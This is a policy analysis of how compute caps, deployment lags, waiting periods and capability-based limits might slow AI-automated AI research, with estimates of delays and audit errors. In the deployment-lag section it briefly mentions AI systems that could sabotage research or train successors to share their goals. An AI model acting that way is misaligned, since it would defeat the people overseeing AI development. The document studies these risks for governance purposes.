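Tadepalli thinks that METR gives AI too much credit. If AI makes researchers K times as productive, they have more ideas worth testing, so each additional chip for experiments is worth more to the company. In Greenblatt's formula, if the price of compute stays the same, the company gains by adding research compute until it has also grown K-fold. Progress then becomes K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K times as fast, and compute accounts for 45% of the joint effect. By Barlark's account, applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% to AI and 36% to research compute, leaving 20% for other causes. METR's interviews offer some support. One Anthropic researcher described being "only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code".

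The argument has weak points, and according to Barlark Tadepalli names several himself:

- The price of compute probably rises as a company uses more, since it has to buy chips or take them from training and customers. For AI's share of the joint effect to reach 80%, though, the price of each additional unit would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling of research compute.
- Anthropic may have been slow to move compute to experiments. To reach the same 80%, it would have to have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year, which Tadepalli finds hard to believe.
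- Labour may deserve more weight than 55%. A split of 90 to 10 would bring AI's share close to METR's figure, but it fits badly with what companies spend on staff and on compute.

If labour and compute are complements, AI's share stays below 75% even when AI makes researchers four times as productive.

Another weakness is that Tadepalli infers the growth in research compute from what a sensible company would do. The prospectus figures give some direct evidence of that growth. Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use probably more than tripled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. But leading developers' compute was already growing more than threefold a year. To explain an *acceleration*, research compute must have grown faster than before, and the spending figures don't show that it did.

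Part of the disagreement is about what to credit to AI. If Anthropic bought more research compute because AI had made it more useful, then AI could fairly get credit for the effect of that extra compute as well as for its direct effect. Tadepalli instead estimates what would have happened if AI had improved while research compute kept to its old path. A government considering a compute cap needs that estimate, but a company's own safety rules may depend on the combined effect. Anthropic's rules set a threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which requires a doubled pace that is plausibly the result of AI automating research, as opposed to faster growth in compute. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's report as showing that the company has already crossed it.

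The two readings imply different effects from a cap on research compute. If the 1.9-fold acceleration is split into multiplicative factors according to the shares above, research compute contributed a factor of about 1.26 in Tadepalli's version. A cap that held research compute to its old growth path would then have left Anthropic working at 1.5 times its old pace. If compute contributed nothing, as on the simplest reading of METR's figure, the same cap would not have slowed Anthropic, but a deployment lag would have removed most of the acceleration. AI Futures Project suggests a lag of perhaps nine months.

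The readings also imply different gains from AI itself. To produce METR's result, AI must have made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive if research compute didn't grow along with AI, but only 1.7 times if it did. In informal polls, the company's staff estimated a gain of about 12 times from its best internal model, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. That forecast fits the 1.7 figure somewhat better, though METR's result is above his range on either reading.

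Even on METR's reading, a deep enough cut in compute would slow research. The 80% describes what changed over the past year, and the effect of a cut depends on the exponents. A company working at twice its old pace would return to the old pace after losing about 79% of its research compute, if its labour stayed the same. Reducing research from about two-thirds of a company's compute to the 15% that Larsen and Dean propose would be nearly as large a cut. METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, although it isn't confident about this. Tadepalli attributes this to Anthropic's ability to add research compute as it needs it, which a cap would remove.

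### Slower growth instead of a one-off cut

A government could also slow the growth of compute without removing existing chips. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how this would affect METR's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, and investment in compute also drives progress in algorithms. Since compute and the horizon both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, they derive that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to compute's, so if compute grows half as fast, the horizon takes twice as long to double.

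Under OpenAI's own projection of its compute, the model predicts that AI systems would reach a time horizon of one month at 80% reliability seven years later than if the trend simply continued. METR forecast a milder effect in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), where it expected limits on compute to slow the horizon's growth "somewhat" and more investment in algorithms to make up part of the difference. At the paper's doubling time of 218 days, the horizon at 50% reliability would take about 4.8 years to grow from 39 minutes to a month. Under the proportional rule, halving the growth of compute would add another 4.8 years.

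These delays are far longer than those from a one-off cut because research gets harder as algorithms improve, which Whitfill and Wu consider more likely. A laboratory that falls behind still has easier improvements ahead of it, so its pace recovers. If it permanently loses half of its research compute, but the remaining compute keeps doubling every seven months and its labour stays the same, its pace drops to 73% at first and then climbs back. In the long run, the laboratory is seven months behind. If its compute grows more slowly after the cut, it falls further behind every year. The recovery in pace also depends on the feedback from AI research remaining weak.

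Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model assumes that software alone cannot make progress accelerate. METR's evidence from Anthropic casts doubt on this assumption, because the company's models improved about twice as fast without faster growth in training compute. If AI labour caused most of this improvement, slower growth in compute would delay progress less than Whitfill, Snodin and Becker predict. If Tadepalli is right, a version of the proportional rule might still hold, with research compute in place of training compute.

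## Can better algorithms replace the compute that is removed?

Better algorithms and data loosen a fixed limit from year to year, so how long it lasts depends on how fast they improve. Suppose they divide the training compute needed for a given capability by g each year. A developer left with 1/k of its compute can then train a model as good as its present one after

t = log k / log g

years. If g is 3, the developer makes up for a tenfold cut in about 2.1 years and for a halving in seven and a half months. If g is 6, it needs about 1.3 years and four and a half months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example at the slower rate: a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would take only about 1,000 in 2024.

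A developer that regains its old level this way is still behind its plan, just as it is when its stock of chips grows back. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reports that the compute for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. Combined with a threefold annual gain in efficiency, "effective compute" grows twelvefold a year, or about 3.6 doublings. A cap that holds compute constant leaves 1.6 of those doublings. If the efficiency gain is sixfold, the cap leaves 2.6 doublings out of 4.6. On these figures, a fixed cap roughly halves the pace of progress but can't keep any particular capability out of reach for long. Both results assume that the cap has no effect on g, which is doubtful.

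### Estimates of the rate

The most familiar figure for algorithmic progress is threefold a year, from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues that covers only the pre-training of language models from 2012 to 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes two similar figures: a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, and about threefold from a study of falling AI prices.

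Newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), also by Ho and colleagues, combines many benchmarks into one capability score, estimates how much of a model's score its training compute explains, and attributes the rest to better software. Its main estimate is sixfold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, measures progress more directly. For each of several scores on a benchmark index, it takes the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model, and fits a trend line to them. The median line falls 16-fold a year, and a weighted average falls almost 60-fold. Ho's best guess, which Epoch AI published in 2026, is tenfold.

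| Estimate | Coverage | Gain per year | Range | Years to offset a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training | 3× | 1.5–64× | 2.1 (0.6–5.7) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pre-training | 6× | 2–50× | 1.3 (0.6–3.3) |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | All training | 10× | 2–50× | 1.0 (0.6–3.3) |
| MIRI, expectation for the next year | Catch-up, with post-training | 20× | 2–200× | 0.8 (0.4–3.3) |

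*The ranges are a 95% interval in the first row, the spread of such intervals across model families in the second and 80% intervals in the last two. The times follow from the formula above.*

The ranges are so wide because the data are sparse and a single model can change the estimates a lot. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well on roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, the gain would be 5^12, or about 240 million-fold. MIRI's trend lines for different scores range from twofold to 30,000-fold a year. One critic thought the high result was due to Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, two models that used unusually large amounts of compute, but the median stayed at 16 when MIRI left them out, according to the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Other objections are harder to dismiss.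 Developers increasingly tune their models to the benchmarks, which makes recent models look more efficient than they are. MIRI also scored reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, at their highest effort, so part of the measured reduction in training compute comes from extra computation during use.

The estimates also measure different things. MIRI measures *catch-up*, meaning how quickly the compute needed to reach a capability falls for others once someone has reached it. Those who follow know that it can be done, may know roughly how, and can often train on the stronger model's outputs. A developer at the frontier has none of this help. The catch-up rate is the right one for judging how long a limit stays effective if it applies to one company or country while others carry on. If the limit applies to everyone, the relevant rate is that of progress at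 the frontier, which is probably slower.

### How much compute does it take to find new algorithms?

A cap could also lower g, since researchers need compute to test their ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, by Peter Barnett of MIRI, is the only study so far to try to measure how much they need. Barnett catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3, or in their predecessors. For each innovation, he added up the operations used to train every model in the original paper, including trial variants, and recorded the combined speed of the chips. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, took 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine whose eight GPUs together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100.

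Barnett tested two caps, one of eight H100s and one on total operations, set at the number used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Each would have ruled out about half of the 36 innovations. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The two caps block different innovations, though. Nine of the 36 in Barnett's list used almost no operations, mostly because they compute the same result faster and can be checked without a full training run. Many of these nine are methods for splitting work across chips, and testing them takes a lot of hardware, in one case the equivalent of about 480 H100s. A cap on hardware would have stopped that work even though a cap on operations would not. Of the 36 innovations, 21 used less than 2 × 10^21 FLOP, and 14 of the 23 with a hardware figure needed no more than eight H100s. Only 13 or 14 of the 36 fall within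 both limits, so imposing both caps would have blocked more than 60%.

Newer innovations also took far more compute. Of the 15 from before 2022, 13 used less than 2 × 10^21 FLOP, while all eight from 2024 used at least that much. Excluding innovations that needed almost no operations, total operations per innovation grew 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), and the hardware grew 2.1-fold (1.4 to 2.8). Chip performance per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more. If these trends hold, the median innovation of 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s, and the median among those that need real training runs will take 10^24 FLOP. Barnett thinks caps at these levels may slow algorithmic progress. Such caps would still be 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train leading models in 2025.

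Current proposals leave companies much more than that. By Epoch AI's median estimate, 15% of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025 was about 180,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 180 projects of the size that Barnett projects for 2028. Hardly any single innovation would therefore need more compute than a cap like Larsen and Dean's allows. But the cap would reduce the number of ideas a company can test at the same time. The labour-compute model in the previous section describes that effect better than a count of permitted innovations does.

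Most of the gaps in Barnett's data make the caps look weaker than they would be:

- He counts only the experiments that researchers published, and not the failed attempts before them.
- An innovation often needs much larger tests before a company risks it in an expensive training run, and many of the original papers don't include any.
- Closed models, whose developers work at the largest scale, are missing, and so are all post-training methods.
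- Thirteen innovations have no hardware figure, among them all eight from 2024. If twelve of these had needed more than eight H100s, which is likely given their large training runs, the hardware cap would have allowed only 15 of the 36.

However, researchers under a cap would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner, run the same chips for longer and look for ideas that take little compute to test. Barnett's papers come from a time when leading laboratories had little reason to do any of this. It is unknown how much compute these savings could replace, but they would have to be very large to undo a trend of 2.5-fold growth a year.

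### Gains that appear only at scale

Counting innovations also gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the Transformer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured how much each change contributes. The researchers removed the known improvements from a small modern model one at a time and recorded how much more compute it then needed to perform equally well. All the improvements together, including the switch to the Transformer, gave less than a tenfold gain at this size. With generous allowances for data and other untested changes, the total stayed under a hundredfold, whereas Ho's threefold rate implies that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

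To find the rest, the researchers compared Transformers with LSTMs, an earlier network design, over a range of sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a low level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, an early Transformer's advantage is 352-fold. The Chinchilla rule of 2022, under which developers divide extra compute evenly between a larger model and more data, also yields larger gains in larger runs. The total gain that the researchers could reconstruct was 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year, and these two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

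Some algorithmic gains grow with scale, so a compute cap would limit them. The Transformer would have fit well under Barnett's caps, so a limit wouldn't have prevented its discovery. But researchers confined to small models would have seen an eightfold gain where the frontier later got several hundredfold, and they might have missed changes that look useless at small scale. Once a developer has adopted a change whose benefit grows with scale, adding compute increases its measured advantage over older methods even if nobody invents anything new. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of models appears to gain 63% in efficiency a year when compared with LSTMs and nothing when compared with ordinary Transformers. Under a fixed cap, only the comparison with Transformers is relevant, because the developer already uses them. The changes that help equally at every scale added up to 2.6-fold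 over eleven years, or about 9% a year. At that pace, better algorithms would take 26 years to offset a tenfold cut in compute.

That figure is an extreme, since it holds only if nobody finds another change as large as the Transformer and if data and post-training add nothing. The evidence behind it is also limited. Epoch AI points out that Gundlach and colleagues experimented with runs of at most 10^18 FLOP and extrapolated to 10^23. Models have also improved recently without much growth in training compute, and better data explain this more easily than scale does.

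Other small experiments give a less extreme picture. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, found that three improvements that work at any size together cut a small model's compute 3.5-fold, while those that need scale save 10- to 50-fold or more. He estimates that improvements that need scale account for perhaps 99% of all gains so far. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), the paper behind his essay, concludes that hardware limits can slow progress but not fully prevent it. Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI could improve itself, objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though few organisations can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that "small" experiments at leading laboratories now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. If he is right, a cap must be well below the size of a full training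 run to interfere with discovery, which agrees with Barnett's projection.

Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, by Patel and Han (2026), measures the gains from algorithms and data separately. They trained small models on every combination of model design and public dataset, using one of each per year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better designs by a factor of 3.7. From the oldest pair to the newest, efficiency rose 1.57-fold a year, which would offset a tenfold cut in compute in about five years. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection helps small models most, because large ones have room to learn from nearly everything. A developer forced by a cap to train smaller models might therefore gain more from careful data selection than it does today. But most of these datasets are selected from the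 same stock of web pages, and a company can't keep improving the selection forever.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, already has something close to Barnett's hardware cap. Contestants try to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on eight H100s. METR (2026) classified all 77 records from May 2024 to March 2026. Over that period the record time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold improvement on fixed hardware, or more than sixfold a year. But ideas imported directly from papers and software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas another 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest only 1.6. Contestants could draw on a backlog of other people's research, some of it from laboratories with far more compute. In two analyses that METR cites, the estimated gain measured in operations is 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year over the longer period since GPT-2's original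 training in 2019.

A single developer under a cap could import ideas in the same way, so the fast rates in the table may be roughly right for it. If every developer were under the cap, none could test ideas at large scale, and a rate between 1.5 and 2 seems a more reasonable guess. Better algorithms would then take three to six years to make up for a tenfold cut. New post-training methods, or AI systems that take over more of the research, could shorten that period. Some ideas from small experiments also prove useful in large models. The speedrun produced Muon, a training method that the developers of the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted.

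### More computation at the time of use

A developer can also make up for a smaller training run by letting the finished model compute for longer on each task. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, cites research suggesting that ten times the inference often helps as much as 3 to 10 times the pre-training. He uses a rule of thumb from within that range:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

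By this rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that gets 10,000 times (four orders of magnitude) the usual inference compute performs about as well as one trained with 10^27 FLOP. To make up for a tenfold cut in training compute, a developer needs 10^(1/0.7), or about 27 times, as much inference compute on each task.

Doing a tenth of the training and 27 times the inference saves compute only if planned inference is less than about 3.5% of planned training. A developer that had planned to use 10^26 FLOP for training and 10^24 for inference would instead use 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP in all, a little over a third of the original total. If it had planned to use 10^26 FLOP for inference as well, the substitution would raise the total more than 13-fold. A popular model's inference is far above the 3.5% level, so a company that has lost most of its chips can't serve the public this way. It could still apply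 the method to a few valuable problems.

Substituting inference for training gets around a limit on training runs much better than it makes up for a cut in chips. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, observes that the legal thresholds, such as the 10^25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act, don't cover inference. He suggests that a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP by using one trained with 10^24, though he offers no measurement. By Ord's rule, that would take about 700 times as much inference per task. The extra inference also reduces how many copies of the model a company can run. If each task takes 100 times as much compute, the same chips handle 1% as many tasks. A company that wants AI systems to do its research would have far fewer of them, or much slower ones.

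The exchange also has technical limits. It works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and on problems that take people a long time. It does less for tasks that depend on knowledge or quick judgement. Many methods reach a plateau beyond which more inference adds nothing, and getting past it takes new research. Ord doubts that a model of GPT-4's level could make good use of 100,000 times its normal inference. However, the plateaus are moving. OpenAI showed its o3 model still improving when it used 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model. A developer also has to train a model to reason at length before the extra inference helps. According to Epoch AI, the first reasoning models gained about as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times as much training compute.

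Ord describes a way to turn inference back into training. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero started with a model that suggested moves, and combined it with a search through thousands of possible continuations. The combination played better than the model alone, so DeepMind trained the model to predict the combination's moves, then repeated the cycle with the improved model. Language-model developers can do something similar by having a model reason at length and training its successor on the best answers. Each cycle uses a lot of inference, but the resulting model needs less of it for a given task. Most of this computation would fall outside a limit on the size of the final training run, but it would count toward a cap on capabilities research as a whole.

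## Does it matter which activity is restricted?

A general cut in compute and a limit on capabilities research can reduce that research by the same amount but affect the rest of a company's work very differently. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 66 of its 100 units of compute for capabilities research. If the company protects that research, a government has to remove 85 units to bring it down to 15, which leaves no compute for customers, misuse classifiers or safety research. A rule that limits capabilities research to 15% of compute reaches the same level without removing any chips.

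Larsen and Dean also give an example of where the freed compute could go. The share of compute used for capabilities falls from 66% to 20%, while the share for customers rises from 19% to 51%. Misuse classifiers and research with little effect on capabilities each grow from 4% to 11%, and 7% stays idle.

A cap on one activity is harder to verify than a general cut, because somebody has to establish what the chips are used for, whereas a government can verify a general cut just by counting them. Much of the proposal deals with this problem.

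### From job logs to an audited cap

The company starts by logging everything it runs. Each entry records the GPU-hours used (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour), the type of chip and the time. For research jobs, the log also records the person responsible, the code and the datasets. The log links each job to any others it started and to the AI agent that launched it, if there was one. For inference, it records the account, the model, the amount of text and whether the data feeds into training. The company also keeps transcripts, unless it has promised a customer not to.

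Next, the company converts all GPU-hours to a common unit and uses AI classifiers and human reviewers to sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. The company's AI researchers count against the cap along with the experiments they run.

Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would be simpler. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, reject this because companies should be able to use their remaining compute for safety research and because outside access spreads power and knowledge about the models. Their own definition leans towards counting too much and disregards activities that take little compute. They suggest dropping one or both of the exemptions for narrow safety work and product development if these cause too many disputes. That would make a 15% cap considerably stricter, since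 the formerly exempt work would have to fit under it.

The third step is to publish the results, perhaps every two weeks. Larsen and Dean want each disclosure to include the overall split, the method behind it, the conversion rates between chips, any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve and an estimated error rate. The company would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects it had classified as non-capabilities, with larger projects more likely to appear. If mislabelled work made up 7% of the compute in those projects, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project 89% of the time. If it made up 1%, the chance would be 26%. A reader would still have to recognise from the description that the project was mislabelled.

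An outside auditor then verifies the disclosure. Larsen and Dean would first include the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires of large AI developers, and later in financial disclosures, where misreporting carries real liability. They see a risk that executives will lie or that employees will conspire without the leadership's knowledge. But they expect companies to do a lot of internal checking, because a chief executive who signs such a report will want to be sure it is true.

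Once this machinery works, a company or government can set the cap. The disclosures alone don't slow anything.

### How long does a 15% cap delay progress?

Larsen and Dean call their estimate of a one-year delay rough, and it assumes that the cap starts in January 2027. The estimate can be checked against the labour-compute formula and the growth of the chip stock.

Reducing the share from 66% to 15% cuts the compute for capabilities research by 77%. With Greenblatt's exponents and unchanged labour, research then runs at 51% of its former pace. If AI systems did all the research, the pace would fall to 23%.

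The loss shrinks as the company grows. If its total compute doubles every seven months, 15% of the total equals the original 66 units after about 15 months. If its compute quadruples every year, this takes about 13 months. From then on, the company has the research compute it would have had 15 (or 13) months earlier without the cap. Its progress is delayed by less than that, because it also did some research during those months.

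How much less depends on how close the intelligence explosion was when the cap began. Suppose the explosion requires a fixed amount of software progress, which the company would complete in 12 months without a cap. With the cap and constant labour, the company needs about 19 months, a delay of seven months. If AI does all the research, the delay is 12 months.

| Months to the explosion without a cap | Delay under a 15% share, constant labour | Delay under a 15% share, AI does all the research | Delay under a fixed amount, constant labour |
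|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| 12 | 7 | 12 | 19 |
| 24 | 11 | 14 | 60 |
| 36 | 13 | 15 | 138 |

*Months. Total compute doubles every seven months. In the last column, research stays at the 15 units that the company could use when the cap began.*

Larsen and Dean's one-year delay is therefore consistent with an explosion that would otherwise begin in about one to two and a half years, depending on how much of the research AI does. The calculation leaves out two opposing effects. A capped company has weaker AI systems doing its research than it would without the cap, which lengthens the delay. But if it earns more by serving more customers, it can buy chips faster, which shortens the delay.

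In the table, the delay also depends greatly on whether the cap limits research to a share of compute or to a fixed amount. A share cap reduces research compute once and then lets it grow at the old rate, so the delay never exceeds 15 months. A fixed cap holds research at 15 units however many chips the company adds. If an explosion was two years away, a share cap would delay it by 11 months and a fixed cap by five years. AI researchers that improve without more compute would shorten the five-year delay, possibly by a lot. The model of Whitfill and colleagues supports the same distinction, because in it the growth of the time horizon is proportional to the growth of compute, and research compute stops growing only under the fixed cap.

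A regulator could get the same effect as a fixed limit by lowering the share as companies grow. To hold research at 15 units while total compute doubles every seven months, the share would have to fall from 15% to 3.4% after 15 months and to 1.4% after two years. Companies would probably resist such a schedule more than a constant share, because a constant share lets a company expand its research by growing, provided it uses 5.7 units of compute for something else for each unit it adds to research. A constant share also lets a company with three times as many chips as a rival do three times as much research.

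### How much does an audit error matter?

Larsen and Dean concede that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a cap gives companies a strong reason to under-report. They argue that further auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under significant pressure to under-report.

The effect on a 15% cap depends on what the 6% is a percentage of. If it is a share of the company's total compute, a company that reports 15% may really be using 21%. That is 40% more research compute than the rule allows, and with constant labour the company's research runs at 60% of the old pace rather than 51%. The maximum delay falls from 15 months to under 12, and the delay to an explosion that was a year away falls by about a quarter. If the 6% is a share of the company's reported capabilities compute, the true figure is at most 15.9%, and the maximum delay falls by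 only about two weeks.

On the first reading, the error matters more the tighter the cap. Under a 5% cap, an error of 6 points more than doubles the company's research compute. A regulator who wants to be sure that research stays below 15% could set the cap at 9%. This approach wouldn't work for long if the cap were a fixed amount of compute, because after 15 months the permitted share would be 3.4%, which is smaller than the error. A fixed amount gives a longer delay in theory, but if the company is growing fast, audits have to become increasingly accurate to enforce it.

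One option in AI Futures Project's August proposals would reduce the need to classify research. Companies would have to devote at least 70% of their compute to outside customers and at least 25% to "transparent" safety research, publishing all the code and results from that research with limited exceptions. The auditor would only have to check that the company had published them. A company that did capabilities research as part of its transparent safety research would be giving the results to its competitors. Only 5% of its compute would remain for everything else, and even if all of it went to capabilities, research would run at about 31% of its old pace. The government would also measure the models' capabilities, for example with an index of many benchmarks, and adjust the minimum shares if progress were faster or slower than intended.

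### Restricting the models that do the research

A compute cap lets a company use its newest model for research as long as it uses little compute. A deployment lag lets it use as much compute as it likes, but only with an older model. Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project compared the two policies in a post. They rate caps as "similarly good or slightly better" and think that if either policy is much more feasible, advocates should push for that one. They also discuss a *freeze*, which bars models above a fixed capability level from AI research. Ideally, they would combine a cap, for its immediate slowdown, with a lag or freeze, for its longer-term and structural benefits.

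The labour-compute formula helps explain why the effect of a lag starts small. If the newest model makes researchers 2.5 times as productive (the higher of the two estimates for Anthropic) and the permitted older model makes them 1.5 times as productive, the lag reduces research to 76% of its unrestricted pace, compared with 51% under the 15% cap. The lag would match the cap only if researchers were about 30% as productive with the older model as with the newest, which might happen once models improve very quickly.

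Unlike a share cap, a lag has more effect the faster one model follows another. If a company produces a better model every six months, a two-month lag lengthens each cycle by at most a third, since people and older models keep working in the meantime. If AI-driven research had cut the cycle to one month, the same lag could triple it. A lag also delays the point at which AI systems become able to sabotage research or train their successors to share their goals, which is one reason AI Futures Project proposes a lag.

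Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, goes further and prefers blocking internal deployment to reallocating compute. He mainly has in mind a system in which a company may use its own new model only if the model passes a risk assessment. The delay would then depend on how dangerous the model is instead of lasting a fixed number of months. This is attractive if assessors can recognise a dangerous model, because the company could use a safe one without waiting. Westover and Sheffield argue, according to Common Dreams (2026), that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell which models are dangerous, and that companies might carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". A fixed lag avoids the need for that judgement, but it holds back harmless models for as long as dangerous ones.

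Both versions still require compute audits. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could ignore the lag on chips that nobody monitors. He therefore considers verified disclosures necessary for nearly every restriction on inputs to AI research, short of switching off the chips, though his overall confidence in the argument is only medium.

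### Amodei's waiting period

The best-known proposal for a lag comes from the head of Anthropic. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for US legislation, including risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he wants to limit how quickly AI can be used to improve AI. Under his proposal, a new frontier model with significantly greater capabilities could not be used to help enhance the capabilities of later models for an initial 60 to 90 days, and a qualified government agency could extend that period substantially.

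Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), it covers any newly trained model that advances the frontier, but it exempts safety work.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effects of a waiting period. A period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day version, if Anthropic kept it up throughout, would delay these milestones by about two weeks and four weeks. The delay for AI research is about as long as the waiting period, and the delay for white-collar work is up to twice as long, presumably because several generations of models have each had to wait by then.

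These figures are medians of wide distributions. Lifland generously assumes that the longer waiting period starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so the real delay would probably be shorter. The AI Futures Project estimates that a 15% cap would cause a much longer delay, of about a year. But both estimates come from the same small organisation, which favours caps, and they use different milestones.

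Lifland also modelled Anthropic's decision to postpone the pre-training of its next model by six weeks. He estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though he thinks the true delay is slightly longer. The effect is small because research continues during the six weeks, so the training run can use better algorithms and data when it starts. The postponement is three times as long as the 14-day wait but delays dangerous capabilities by only about a fifth as much.

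Critics disagree about whether the waiting period is too weak or too dangerous. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, told TechCrunch that it was "too fast" and that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, Common Dreams reports. Charlie Bullock of LawAI agrees with many of the proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. The only bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. The AI entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam objected that the plan has no safeguard against the officials who would enforce it and that incumbents would end up writing the rules, according to Freedom Bunker. His objection applies more strongly to the agency's open-ended power to extend the waiting period than to a fixed number of days.

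### Limiting results, or waiting for a trigger

Leicht distinguishes three kinds of pacing. Input limits reduce the resources for AI development, safety gates stop development until a developer meets a safety standard, and speed limits restrict how much progress a developer may make in a given time. He considers input limits, such as the 15% cap, easy to game. An audit error of six points is one measure of how much companies might gain by gaming the cap. He also thinks practical problems make most forms of pacing almost unworkable today.

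Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes safety limits based on measurements of the model instead of its compute. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that he wants all developers to commit to common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not to cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a concrete milestone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the plan.

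Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For each token (a word or part of a word), the model assigns a probability p to the one that actually comes next, and

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on it would be a minimum. The limit would apply whether a developer reached it through more chips, better algorithms or better data, so substituting one for another would not loosen it. Comparisons would have to use the same text and correct for differences in how models divide it into tokens.

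Perplexity is a weak basis for a limit because it mainly reflects pre-training. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, pre-training took 90–99% of a model's training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Developers now rely heavily on distillation, artificial data and training in reasoning, which can make a model far more capable without making it much better at predicting ordinary text. Pachocki's "other measurements" would have to capture those gains. He hasn't said where the first limit should be or when it should apply, so nobody can yet estimate the delay. A limit just beyond today's best model would constrain developers almost at once, but one set much further out might not do so for years.

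The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, would restrict nothing until there is evidence of danger. The government would specify in advance which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and at what level. Companies that crossed a threshold would get incentives to move compute and staff from that research to spreading the use of existing AI or making further automation safer. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues explain that they set this condition because they are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks. They want any policy adopted now to have few drawbacks or be useful even if automated research never becomes dangerous, and to avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.

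Waiting for a trigger shortens the delay. In the table above, a 15% cap that starts two years before an explosion delays it by 11 to 14 months, while one that starts six months before delays it by five to nine. A conditional policy can therefore achieve under half of the early cap's effect at the low end of these ranges and more than half at the high end, but only if everything is ready when the threshold is crossed. Companies would need months to build the logs, and auditors would need practice. Fist and colleagues say their strategy will be impossible to implement without preparation now.

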